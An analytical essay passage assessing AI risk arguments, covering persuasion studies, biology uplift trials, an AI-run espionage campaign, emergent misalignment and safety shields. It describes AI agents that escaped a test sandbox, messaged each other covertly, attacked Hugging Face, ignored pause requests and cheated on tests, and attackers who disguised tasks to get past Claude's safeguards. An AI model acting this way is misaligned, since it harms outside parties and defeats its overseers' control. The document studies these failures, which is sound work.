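In the experiments on political attitudes, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages with a person or an AI system, usually for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters had chosen the issues, researched them in advance and could win up to £1,000.

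| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters then practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, but they still trailed it by about four points. The gap disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a human. This restriction reduced the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12. The number of claims predicted how persuasive a conversation was better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

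This is close to what Marcus feared. A system that produces facts and errors faster than anyone can check them does not need deep understanding to change minds. In another of the experiments, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Conversations with AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

The effects faded, however. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants in the political experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was no longer detectable about four and a half months after the charity experiment. Participants were also paid to take part, and few voters will spend 14 minutes talking to a campaign's chatbot. So the experiments are compatible with the quiet elections of 2024, when the main obstacle was getting anyone's attention.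 Companies that run popular chatbots face less of an obstacle, because hundreds of millions of people already talk to them every week. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that these companies could influence public debates by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

AI models have become more persuasive as they have improved. Early systems were on average no more persuasive than people, and an AI debating system described in 2021 could not match professional debaters. Anyone who judged the danger of AI persuasion by the models of 2021 would have underestimated it.

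### Beginners in a biology laboratory

Making a dangerous virus takes much more skill than writing propaganda. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models could supply that skill to beginners. They gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks in an equipped laboratory. Everyone could use the internet, but only a random half could use language models, which were the best from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off.

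The participants worked on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to grow human cells, assemble DNA and produce a virus carrying a gene for a fluorescent protein, and nobody taught them how. Only 4 of the 77 people with language models (5.2 percent) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6 percent).

The models appeared to help with parts of the work. In growing cells, 69 percent of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55 percent of those without, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. An analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that they made success less likely, to 2.62.

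For DNA assembly, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and beginners didn't know enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. As a skeptic would predict, the models did well on written biology tests but were much less useful when a novice had to act on their answers.

The trial is weak evidence that the danger is small. The researchers had planned for about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the language model group to succeed. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, noting that newer systems built for biology make fewer errors in analysing sequences. A trained biologist could also catch mistakes that defeated the beginners. But the researchers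 supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

### An espionage campaign run largely by AI

An attacker breaking into a computer can often test an AI system's answer within seconds, for example by trying a stolen password. Errors therefore set the attacker back much less than they would in biology.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The attacks succeeded in a handful of cases.

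The operators told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Their software divided each attack into small jobs that looked harmless on their own. Claude searched the targets' networks for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by value. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a human then spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next stage.

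Claude also hallucinated, claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work and presenting public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but Claude still did most of the work of breaking into well-resourced organisations. The case is therefore a good answer to the consistency objection.

The figures come from the company that sells the model, which has reasons to present it as both powerful and closely watched. The humans also chose the targets and approved the most important decisions, and stealing data is far less harmful than causing mass death. But break-ins give an attacker access that nobody granted, and the same skills could be used against a power grid.

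This danger grew because the models improved. Marcus's cyber examples in 2023 mostly involved deceiving people with convincing text. By late 2025 a model could carry out long technical tasks with little supervision, and Anthropic reported that cyber capabilities had doubled in six months in its tests. If deep learning had stalled in 2022, as many readers took Marcus to be predicting, an attack like this would probably not have been possible.

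His distinction between AI risk and AGI risk therefore needs amending, because the risk without general intelligence does not depend on whether AGI arrives but does depend on how capable AI becomes. P(C|not G) covers both a future in which AI stays at its 2023 level and one in which it keeps improving but stops just short of general intelligence. Someone might reasonably put the risk at 1 percent in the first future and 5 percent in the second. Doubt about capability can thus lower P(C|not G) as well as P(G), but only if it concerns the particular skills that make an attack possible, rather than just common sense or the full breadth of human ability.

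### Harms that accumulate

Everything described so far falls well short of Marcus's threshold for catastrophe, an incident that kills one percent of humanity. But in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that smaller harms could add up to an existential catastrophe, which she defines as human extinction or a decline from which humanity never recovers.

She contrasts two routes to it. A *decisive* risk is the possibility of a sudden, large event, such as a superintelligent machine taking over the world's resources to pursue its goal. An *accumulative* risk builds up through many less severe disruptions. Each one weakens the institutions that help a society recover, until an event the society could once have survived causes a permanent collapse. She compares this to climate change, in which each emission is tiny but the combined effect may be irreversible.

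Kasirzadeh illustrates the slower route with a scenario set in 2040. Fake media have made it hard to know what is true, surveillance has eroded trust in governments, and automation has caused mass unemployment. Hackers then use AI to attack power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash financial markets that AI trading has already made fragile. People no longer believe official announcements, so governments struggle to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

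The scenario directly challenges Mitchell's argument that layers of institutions and technology protect society. Mitchell treats those layers as fairly stable, whereas Kasirzadeh argues that AI could wear them down together. An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. If five protective systems each have a 10 percent chance of failing and the failures are independent, all five fail together once in 100,000 cases (0.1⁵). If instead the first has a 10 percent chance of failing and each failure gives the next system a 50 percent chance of failing, the probability of losing all five is about 0.6 percent (0.1 × 0.5⁴), which is 625 times higher.

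Nobody has measured how strongly such failures are connected. Kasirzadeh responds to the objection that her model is too complex to be useful by arguing that the complexity is realistic. She recommends computer simulations and a network of bodies that monitor different sectors for early warnings. That is a reasonable research programme, but until someone carries it out, the scenario describes how a collapse might happen and gives little idea of how likely it is.

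There is some evidence for the early stages. *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reported that experts feared voters would begin to doubt real footage as well as believe fakes. When Ahmed and colleagues tested popular chatbots in 2026, most could not identify AI-generated images, even ones they had made themselves. But the research behind *Don't Panic Yet* suggests that many people still turn to established news organisations. Studies also find that people are good at spotting false news stories but too suspicious of true ones, which makes lost trust a more plausible danger than mass deception.

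Kasirzadeh's scenario also assumes much more than mediocre AI. In it, automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, AI systems maintain and improve themselves, and small laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Systems that could do all this would be close to general intelligence by many definitions. Someone who expects AI to remain shallow therefore cannot cite the whole scenario as a reason for worry, though the parts about surveillance and lost trust require less capable AI.

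The last step is the hardest to defend. Past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected. Covid-19 showed how quickly a local crisis can become global, but it did not show that the damage would be permanent, and the same connections let countries share vaccines and supplies. Accumulating harms could plausibly contribute to a war or a breakdown that killed 80 million people. The extinction that Yudkowsky fears would also require something to kill the survivors, including those in places that depend very little on power grids or financial markets.

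## Unreliable language models as evidence that AI is hard to control

Marcus complains that language models invent facts and break simple rules. This unreliability can be a reason to fear them as well as to expect little from them. Developers have tried for years to stop their models from making things up, which customers badly want, but nobody has reliably managed it. If developers cannot guarantee that a model will be truthful, they presumably cannot guarantee other properties, including safety. If more powerful systems are no easier to control, somebody will eventually build a dangerous one without knowing how to control it.

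Marcus used a short version of this argument in his essay on p(doom), against LeCun's confidence that machines would be obedient. He worried that Meta, LeCun's employer at the time, was so bad at making models that don't hallucinate. In *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically* (July 2025), he approvingly quoted Yudkowsky's claim that the AI industry was decades away from the level of safety and professionalism in the Chernobyl control room on the night the reactor exploded.

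Marcus and Yudkowsky hold this view for opposite reasons. Marcus thinks a system trained on data is too shallow to represent a moral principle, let alone reason about one. Yudkowsky expects powerful systems to understand such principles but pursue something else. A more capable model might therefore solve the problem Marcus describes while making Yudkowsky's worse.

### Unable, or aiming at the wrong thing

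An AI system can fail because it cannot do the task, or because training gave it the wrong aim or no firm aim. GPT-3 treated grape juice as poison because it could not predict the result of mixing two juices. Later models could, and they no longer made this mistake.

A boat-racing program from about a decade ago failed differently. It learned to circle the same targets to collect points and never finished the course. Its developers had rewarded it for points, and it was good at getting them. A more capable program would have collected more points without getting any closer to the finish. Researchers call this reward hacking. A rough way to tell the two kinds of failure apart is to ask whether the failure would disappear if the same system were much more capable.

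By this test, hallucination is only partly an inability. A model that gives a false date of birth for an obscure chemist may be unable to produce the right date, but it could have answered "I don't know." Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that models present guesses as facts because the usual tests reward guessing. If a right answer scores one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, then a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, so guessing always scores better than "I don't know." If a wrong answer loses a point, a guess with probability p of being right scores 2p − 1 on average, so guessing scores better only when p is above one half. A more knowledgeable model has fewer gaps, but under the first scoring rule it will still present guesses as facts when it lacks the answer.

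Part of the best-known failure of language models comes from developers rewarding the wrong thing. They can change the scoring, which is encouraging, but it is discouraging that the industry made such a simple mistake for years on a property that people can check.

### Bing and Grok

In February 2023, Microsoft released a chatbot built on an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine. The chatbot insisted to one user that the year was still 2022 and scolded him for disagreeing. It told Kevin Roose, a New York Times reporter, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife.

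The wrong year was an ordinary error that access to a calendar would have prevented. The declaration of love was fluent and suited the conversation, which Roose had steered towards the chatbot's hidden desires. Training had apparently not given the model a consistent way to behave in long conversations of that sort, so it continued the drama. Microsoft soon limited conversations to five questions each, which kept the model out of such situations but did not teach it how to behave in them.

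xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had a worse failure in July 2025. Its model Grok, which answers questions on the social network X, posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed a recent update and picked out three lines in Grok's instructions. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. Some of those posts were extremist. Marcus inferred that a handful of tiny changes could have huge consequences that nobody predicted, and that xAI's main method of alignment was trial and error.

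Grok was able to match a tone, and a more capable model might have matched it better. But Grok had no firm aim that took priority over the new instructions. A human press officer given the same instructions would have understood that they did not extend to praising Hitler. A more capable model might be better at working out such unstated limits, but it will respect them only if its training has taught it to.

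Marcus acknowledged that most other large models did not share these tendencies. The episode is therefore stronger evidence of carelessness at xAI than of a limit that every developer faces, though it still led him to raise his estimate of the risk of extinction.

### From false facts to unsafe behaviour

An untruthful language model isn't necessarily dangerous, because a model that invents facts may still be kept to narrower rules. To avoid ever inventing a fact, it would have to distinguish true statements from false ones on every subject a user might raise. A rule against issuing refunds without permission covers only one kind of action, and ordinary software can enforce it from outside the model.

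The inference would be stronger if a fault in one part of a model's behavior tended to come with faults in others. Jan Betley and colleagues found evidence of this in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant, asked for help with code, supplied insecure code without mentioning the flaw. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave alarming answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20 percent of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did.

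In a control experiment, the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class on computer security. Training on the same code then produced almost none of this behaviour, so the code alone was not responsible. The model seems to have learned something broader from deceiving its users, an effect Betley and colleagues called emergent misalignment.

Later work makes emergent misalignment seem less mysterious, but it remains a problem for developers. Researchers at OpenAI found that further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored a model's good behaviour. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules, which control how strongly each stage of training changes the weights. They found no convincing schedule that taught the narrow task equally well with less harm to the model's behaviour elsewhere,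 but they could use the network's internal activity on the test questions before the narrow training to predict which answers would be bad afterwards.

Developers have more reason to worry about faults they do not know about than about known ones. No company sets out to train a commercial model on deceptive code, and a known fault that a few hundred examples can repair is a modest danger. But a developer who tested the altered model only on programming would have missed its talk of enslaving humans.

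### How reliable agents are

An agent that takes actions can do more damage than a chatbot that gets facts wrong. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files, and on 26 airline customer service tasks. Each agent tried each task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of data and deliberately made some software tools fail.

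Consistency was calculated as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeeded. An agent that succeeds in all five attempts scores 1, and so does one that fails in all five, because users at least know what to expect from it. Four successes out of five give 0.36, and three give 0.04.

Accuracy rose a great deal over 24 months, but overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability rose moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on the general ones. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The agents handled broken tools better than a polite rewording of the same request.

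These findings support the claim that developers have not made their models dependable. But the newest models did better on safety than older ones, breaking the airline's rules (for example, by changing a booking without permission) much less often. Developers can evidently make models safer while they remain undependable, which counts against inferring that models are unsafe because they hallucinate.

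Rabanser and colleagues note that they tested only a narrow range of what agents do and used a language model to judge the violations. They also point out that even a perfectly reliable agent could consistently pursue a goal its users did not want. Two of them, Kapoor and Narayanan, also argue that AI will spread slowly, and poor reliability fits that view.

Reducing violations doesn't guarantee that an agent will follow the rules. Suppose an agent completes all 130 airline runs (26 × 5) without breaking a rule. If the runs are independent, an agent with a true violation rate as high as 2.3 percent would still do this one time in 20. American aviation rules aim for no more than one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours. By the same arithmetic, demonstrating that rate through testing alone would take about three billion hours without such an error. Aircraft engineers also analyse how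 each part can fail, which nobody can yet do for the weights of a large neural network.

#### The gap between 50 and 80 percent

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI agents can do, has a popular measure of a different side of reliability. METR records how long skilled people take to do a large set of mostly software tasks, then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human time. An agent's 50 percent time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which its predicted chance of success is 50 percent. The 80 percent horizon is defined the same way.

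In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. When METR first released that figure, it put the model's 80 percent horizon at only 27 minutes. Tasks apparently have to be about a tenth as long for the model to succeed 80 percent of the time rather than 50 percent.

Much of this gap comes from differences between tasks rather than from unreliability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results only on the rest.

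The two horizons also come from the same curve, which has only two adjustable numbers. Improving at very hard tasks flattens an agent's curve, which can lower its 80 percent horizon even though it has not got worse at anything. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data with a more flexible curve and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Opus 4.5's 27 minutes falls in that range, where a small change in ability can move the horizon a long way.

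Safety depends on much higher rates of success, where the method is unreliable. In METR's model, the odds of success are (H/t)^b, where H is the 50 percent horizon, t is the length of the task for a human and b sets the steepness of the curve. The two figures for Opus 4.5 imply that b is about 0.58. Extending the curve to 99 percent gives a horizon of about seven seconds, which reflects the shape of the curve more than the model's ability. METR doesn't publish 99 percent horizons, and its January note estimates that measuring them would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths.

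Some evidence comes from real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), Naam argued that OpenAI's data on how its staff use AI showed 80 percent horizons growing much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models continued to improve quickly on tasks where a computer can check the answer but were weaker on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful.

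This unevenness matters for control because developers improve models fastest on tasks that a program can check, such as coding and mathematics. No program can check whether an agent stayed within the spirit of its instructions, so safety may improve more slowly than dangerous skills.

### Random errors and systematic ones

Someone preparing for failures needs to know whether they will be random or systematic. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this by asking models each question at least 30 times. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has a systematic error, or bias, while variance measures how much a model's answers scatter. They define incoherence as variance divided by total error, which is bias squared plus variance.

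The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family of open models on science and general knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the more incoherent its errors became. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared short and long attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones but still clearly more incoherent.

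The effect of size was less clear. In the Qwen3 family, larger models were more coherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones they were the same or less coherent, and that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. The larger of these networks learned to aim for the lowest point faster than they learned to move towards it steadily.

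Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI would sometimes cause industrial accidents but would be less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. That would make takeover less likely, but their measure, incoherence, is easy to misread because it is the share of a model's error that comes from variance. Suppose a small model has an error of 10, of which 4 is variance, and a larger model has an error of 4, of which 3 is variance. Incoherence rises from 40 to 75 percent, although the larger model has less bias and less variance.

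A more serious limit is that nearly all these tasks had a clear right answer, and training had rewarded roughly the right thing. Hägele and colleagues say that when the training goal itself is mistaken, they would expect the systematic part of the error to dominate as models improve. For example, the more the boat-racing program practiced, the more consistently it failed to finish the race.

Random errors also shrink when something corrects them. Averaging several answers to the same question reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers. An agent acting in the real world cannot average its actions, because it may be unable to undo the first, but it can often notice a failure and try again.

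### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models in what it thought was an isolated environment. The agents got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot". Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), so the public need not rely entirely on OpenAI's account.

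These agents do not seem too weak for their task. They found unknown flaws, divided up the work and kept going for days. Fortune (2026) quoted a Hugging Face employee who had helped investigate and thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping out what it could do, with some caution. OpenAI likewise found no malice and said the agents were trying to pass the test.

Some of the models recognised the limits. One wrote in its reasoning that attacking an outside company was "arguably unauthorized", but carried on because the attack might lead to the goal. Others refused to take part, and some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. The models could evidently tell that this was wrong, but they did not reliably act on that knowledge.

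OpenAI traced the behaviour partly to training. In a training run that contributed to the main model involved, agents increasingly probed the limits of their environment to cheat, and the training then rewarded this. The tests also gave the agents a reason to cheat, because no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 problems and the agents had no good way to give up. Of the problems that the agents discussed with each other, 93 percent were among those 198.

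The agents had the wrong aim, which was to pass the test by whatever means worked. Inability contributed too. Most of the agents had already obtained the answers by cheating, but they wrongly expected the scoring program to check how they had done it, so they went on attacking Hugging Face, which did not improve their scores. A more capable agent might have solved more problems honestly, but it would also have had better ways to cheat on the rest.

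The incident is strong evidence for one part of the argument from unreliability, that greater power does not by itself make a system easier to control. It is compatible with Rabanser and colleagues' finding that newer models break fewer rules. Their scale gives the worst violations a weight of 1 and minor ones 0.25, which suits an airline's help desk. But a break-in at another company would count for no more than a serious mistake with a refund, so a model's score could improve every year while its rarest failures became far more harmful.

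The incident is weaker evidence that control is impossible. OpenAI had left off many of the protections it uses for customers. When it later tested the model inside the ChatGPT product, with the usual instructions, attempts to compromise its infrastructure became more than 100 times rarer. This large an improvement suggests that negligence explains much of what happened, though the attempts did not stop entirely, even with the precautions of one of the best-funded laboratories in the world.

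### Too clumsy to take over

Unreliability may also protect people. To seize power, a machine would have to carry out a long plan, hide it and adapt when things went wrong, and a system that loses track of its task would do this badly. Marcus himself wrote that Grok was "hardly smart enough to map out an effective world domination". On this view, shallow AI raises the risk of accidents but lowers the risk of takeover, which should reassure someone who worries mainly about extinction.

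The protection can be strong. If a plan has 1,000 steps and an agent gets each one right 99 percent of the time, the whole plan succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). But the protection is fragile. If the agent notices and repairs 95 percent of its mistakes, only one step in 2,000 goes wrong for good, and the chance of success rises to about 61 percent (0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰), even though the agent still gets 1 percent of steps wrong on the first attempt.

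*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced METR's time horizons, attributes their growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. This can be consistent with the small reliability gains that Rabanser and colleagues found, because an agent can complete tasks more often while still taking a different and unpredictable route each time.

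Using many agents can also make up for the unreliability of each one. If each of 700 agents has a 1 percent chance of finding a way in, and their attempts are independent, at least one will almost certainly succeed. The real chance would be lower because copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. But the agents in July shared their discoveries, so one success could help all of them. The attack went ahead even though, according to OpenAI, agents got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause.

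A large, clumsy group is also easy to notice. If each of the 700 has a 1 percent chance of giving itself away, the chance that none does is less than one in 1,000. Being easy to notice may be the best protection that unreliability offers, but it works only if somebody is watching and responds. An internal team at OpenAI saw signs of unauthorised messages and internet access in late May. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, and engineers rebuilt the affected service without understanding what had happened. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. OpenAI calculated that its monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in if the system had been running on these tests.

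The protection that models' unreliability provides will end first for harms that need only persistence and technical skill, and it has already ended for some kinds of hacking. It should last longer for anything that depends on judgement with slow or ambiguous feedback, such as winning political allies or keeping a plan secret for years. METR's latest results suggest that models are still weak at such work. The protection will end early if people hand over power themselves, because an agent that already runs a company's computers or a country's weapons does not need a 1,000-step plan to do harm.

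Skeptics who expect deep learning to stay unreliable can reasonably expect some protection from an AI takeover, because clumsy systems are unlikely to manage one. But they can't also count on developers to make AI dependable enough for important work, since the same improvements would remove that clumsiness. Companies have a strong incentive to fix failures that stop an agent from finishing its task, because customers notice them at once. A wrong aim, though, may go unnoticed as long as the agent appears to be doing its job.

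## Whether neurosymbolic and hybrid systems would be safer

Marcus proposes to make AI more reliable with hybrid, or neurosymbolic, systems, which combine neural networks with the explicit rules of ordinary programming. In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus (2020) argued that AI would need such rules, a large store of knowledge and internal models of the world before people could trust it in their homes, on the roads and in hospitals.

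He called hybrid designs necessary for robust intelligence but not sufficient. He added in a footnote that reliability does not guarantee trustworthiness, which also depends on values and good engineering practice. So he has never claimed that adding symbols makes a system safe, and the claim worth testing is that it makes safety easier to achieve.

### A shield for a water tank

The simplest kind of safety hybrid puts a rule checker, or "shield", between a learning system and the world. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) give the example of a 100-litre hot-water tank. A controller, which could be a neural network, opens and closes the inlet valve and learns by trial and error to use as little energy as possible. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change, to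 limit wear.

The shield needs a description of the tank as well as these rules. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, and people draw off between 0 and 1. Suppose the tank holds 94 litres and the network proposes opening the valve. The valve would have to stay open for three seconds, and in the worst case the tank would gain 6 litres and be full, so the shield blocks the action. At 93 litres, the worst case is 99 litres, so the shield allows it.

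To find such limits automatically, Alshiekh and colleagues treat the problem as a game in which the environment makes the worst moves that the description permits. The shield blocks only those actions after which the environment could force a violation. They prove that, if the description is correct, the system will always follow the rules, both during and after training, however badly the network has learned. Testing alone cannot give this assurance. Nobody has to understand the network, because the shield checks only its proposed actions.

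The proof guarantees safety only if the description is accurate. If a plumber fits a wider pipe that lets in 3 litres a second, the shield will still open the valve at 93 litres, and three seconds later the tank could need to hold 102, even though the mathematics contains no error. Alshiekh and colleagues set up the game so that any behaviour outside the description counts as a win for the controller, because the shield's guarantee does not cover it.

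A correct description does not help if the rules leave something out. The tank's rules don't account for people wanting hot water. If a nearly empty tank costs less to heat, the network could save energy by keeping only a few litres in it. The household would have cold showers, but the shield would approve every action because none broke a rule.

The shield also has to stay on, because a network whose bad choices are always replaced may never learn to avoid them. Alshiekh and colleagues warn that unsafe actions may remain in what it has learned. Anyone who switched the shield off for a test, much as OpenAI left off many of its usual protections before the Hugging Face break-in, would expose that unsafe behavior.

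Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) note in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that most shields require exact probabilities for the outcomes of each action, a requirement "seldom met in practice". Their method estimates the probabilities from data and keeps a range around each estimate. Suppose a valve has closed properly in all 1,000 recorded attempts. A shield that used the observed frequency as the true probability would treat a jam as impossible. But a valve that jams 0.3 percent of the time would produce the same record about one time in 20 (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰), so a cautious shield plans for a 0.3 percent chance of a jam.

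Hamel-De le Court and colleagues found that shields built on single best estimates could break the safety limit, while theirs kept to it. In return, they guarantee only that, with high confidence, the chance of breaking a rule stays below a level the engineers choose. The guarantee also requires data from the same conditions in which the system will run.

### Reasoning that people can read and correct

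Marcus hopes hybrid systems will do much more than control a valve. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) propose pairing language models with Cyc, a logic-based system that Doug Lenat's company had been building for four decades. His team spent about 2,000 person-years writing tens of millions of commonsense facts and rules by hand, such as that a horse has one head throughout its life.

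Cyc answers questions by chaining these rules together. For example, it can infer that a person watching their daughter take her first step is smiling, because people love their children, a first step is an accomplishment, people are happy when someone they love succeeds, and happy people smile. Anyone with access can read each step and see where each rule came from. If a conclusion is wrong, an engineer can find the rule responsible and change it without retraining. By contrast, a language model's knowledge is spread across billions of weights, and the reasoning it writes out may not be what produced its answer.

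A medical project that used Cyc shows the benefit. Databases of patients' genes and diseases contained many correlations, most of them noise. For each one, Cyc looked for a chain of causes that could explain it, and in one case it traced early osteoporosis back to a mutation through about ten steps. The steps implied other findings, such as a slightly raised level of vitamin D, which researchers could check against patients' records. If an explanation was wrong, these checks could show them which step had failed.

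Readable reasoning can still be wrong. Lenat and Marcus acknowledge that although Cyc's logic is sound, nearly all of its rules hold only by default, so it produces strong arguments rather than proofs. Cyc often builds arguments a hundred steps long. If such an argument relied on 100 separate rules, each with an independent 1 percent chance of not applying, it would hold only about 37 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). Cyc reduces this problem by weighing arguments for and against each answer and preferring the more specific ones, but this works only for exceptions covered by its knowledge base.

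Cyc can also run out of time. It has more than 1,100 specialised reasoning programs and used to have a general theorem prover as a last resort. Lenat disclosed in a footnote that the prover had timed out on more than a million queries in a row, so his team had switched it off. Losing the prover made little difference to Cyc's usefulness, but unfinished searches matter in a safety check. If Cyc finds no argument that an action would be harmful, the action may be harmless, or Cyc may have run out of time before finding the argument.

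The weakest point in a pairing of Cyc with a language model may be the translation between them. Lenat and Marcus describe asking GPT-3 to translate into Cyc's logical language the question of whether someone had touched a blue object in the capital of France on a certain date. The result looked nearly right, but it represented the date, rather than a person, as touching the object. A rule checker given a similarly garbled plan could approve something no human would. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, but a neural network would still decide what the symbols refer to, so a rule against driving into pedestrians would protect only the people whom the car's vision system had labelled as pedestrians.

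Cyc also shows that a system with readable rules can still be closed to outsiders. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) accepts much of Lenat and Marcus's diagnosis but proposes a different commonsense reasoner. It objects that Cyc is complex and proprietary, and suggests that this may be why few researchers outside the company adopted it. Outsiders without access to Cyc cannot check its rules, so for them it is hardly more transparent than a commercial language model.

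### Moral and legal rules

Lenat and Marcus also want a trustworthy AI to have explicit ethics that everyone it affects could read. They suggest a core of principles such as not lying and not causing harm. They admit that the principles conflict (a doctor who resets a dislocated shoulder causes pain) and that people will never agree on a single list. They propose many contexts, each of which inherits general principles and revises them, much as Cyc already keeps facts about *Star Wars* apart from facts about the real world.

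In July 2025, after Grok praised Hitler, Marcus wrote that building alignment through training data alone "is a mess" and that he could not see how it would ever work without systems that can represent and reason about moral principles.

The Hugging Face incident a year later partly tests this, because at least one of the agents recognised that the attack was arguably unauthorised and went ahead anyway. Marcus could fairly answer that a hybrid would automatically block any attack it classified as unauthorised, which is a real advantage over relying on training to make a model follow its own conclusion. But the block depends on classifying the attack correctly. If the network being checked also supplies the description of the target, training that rewards it for passing the check may teach it to describe the target as authorised.

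Explicit rules work best when software can check the facts they depend on. Banks enforced rules like "No payment above £500 without a manager's approval" long before language models. "Do not deceive the customer" is much harder to enforce, because someone or something has to judge what the customer will believe. Grok's failure was of this harder kind. A list of banned words might have caught "MechaHitler", but not a polite argument with the same message.

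### Proof for powerful systems

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple and colleagues, applies reasoning like the shield's to far more powerful systems. Bengio, Russell and Tegmark are among its co-authors, so the proposal comes largely from people who fear loss of control. It has three parts:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world.
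- A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

In the tank example, the flow rates are the world model, the rules about overflowing and wear are the specification, and the program that solves the game is the verifier. The AI system can be an ordinary neural network, as long as the verifier can check what it does. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that power stations and other critical infrastructure already have to meet high safety standards. They think AI may soon be at least as critical, and that above some threshold of risk or capability, its developers should have to provide the evidence that it is safe.

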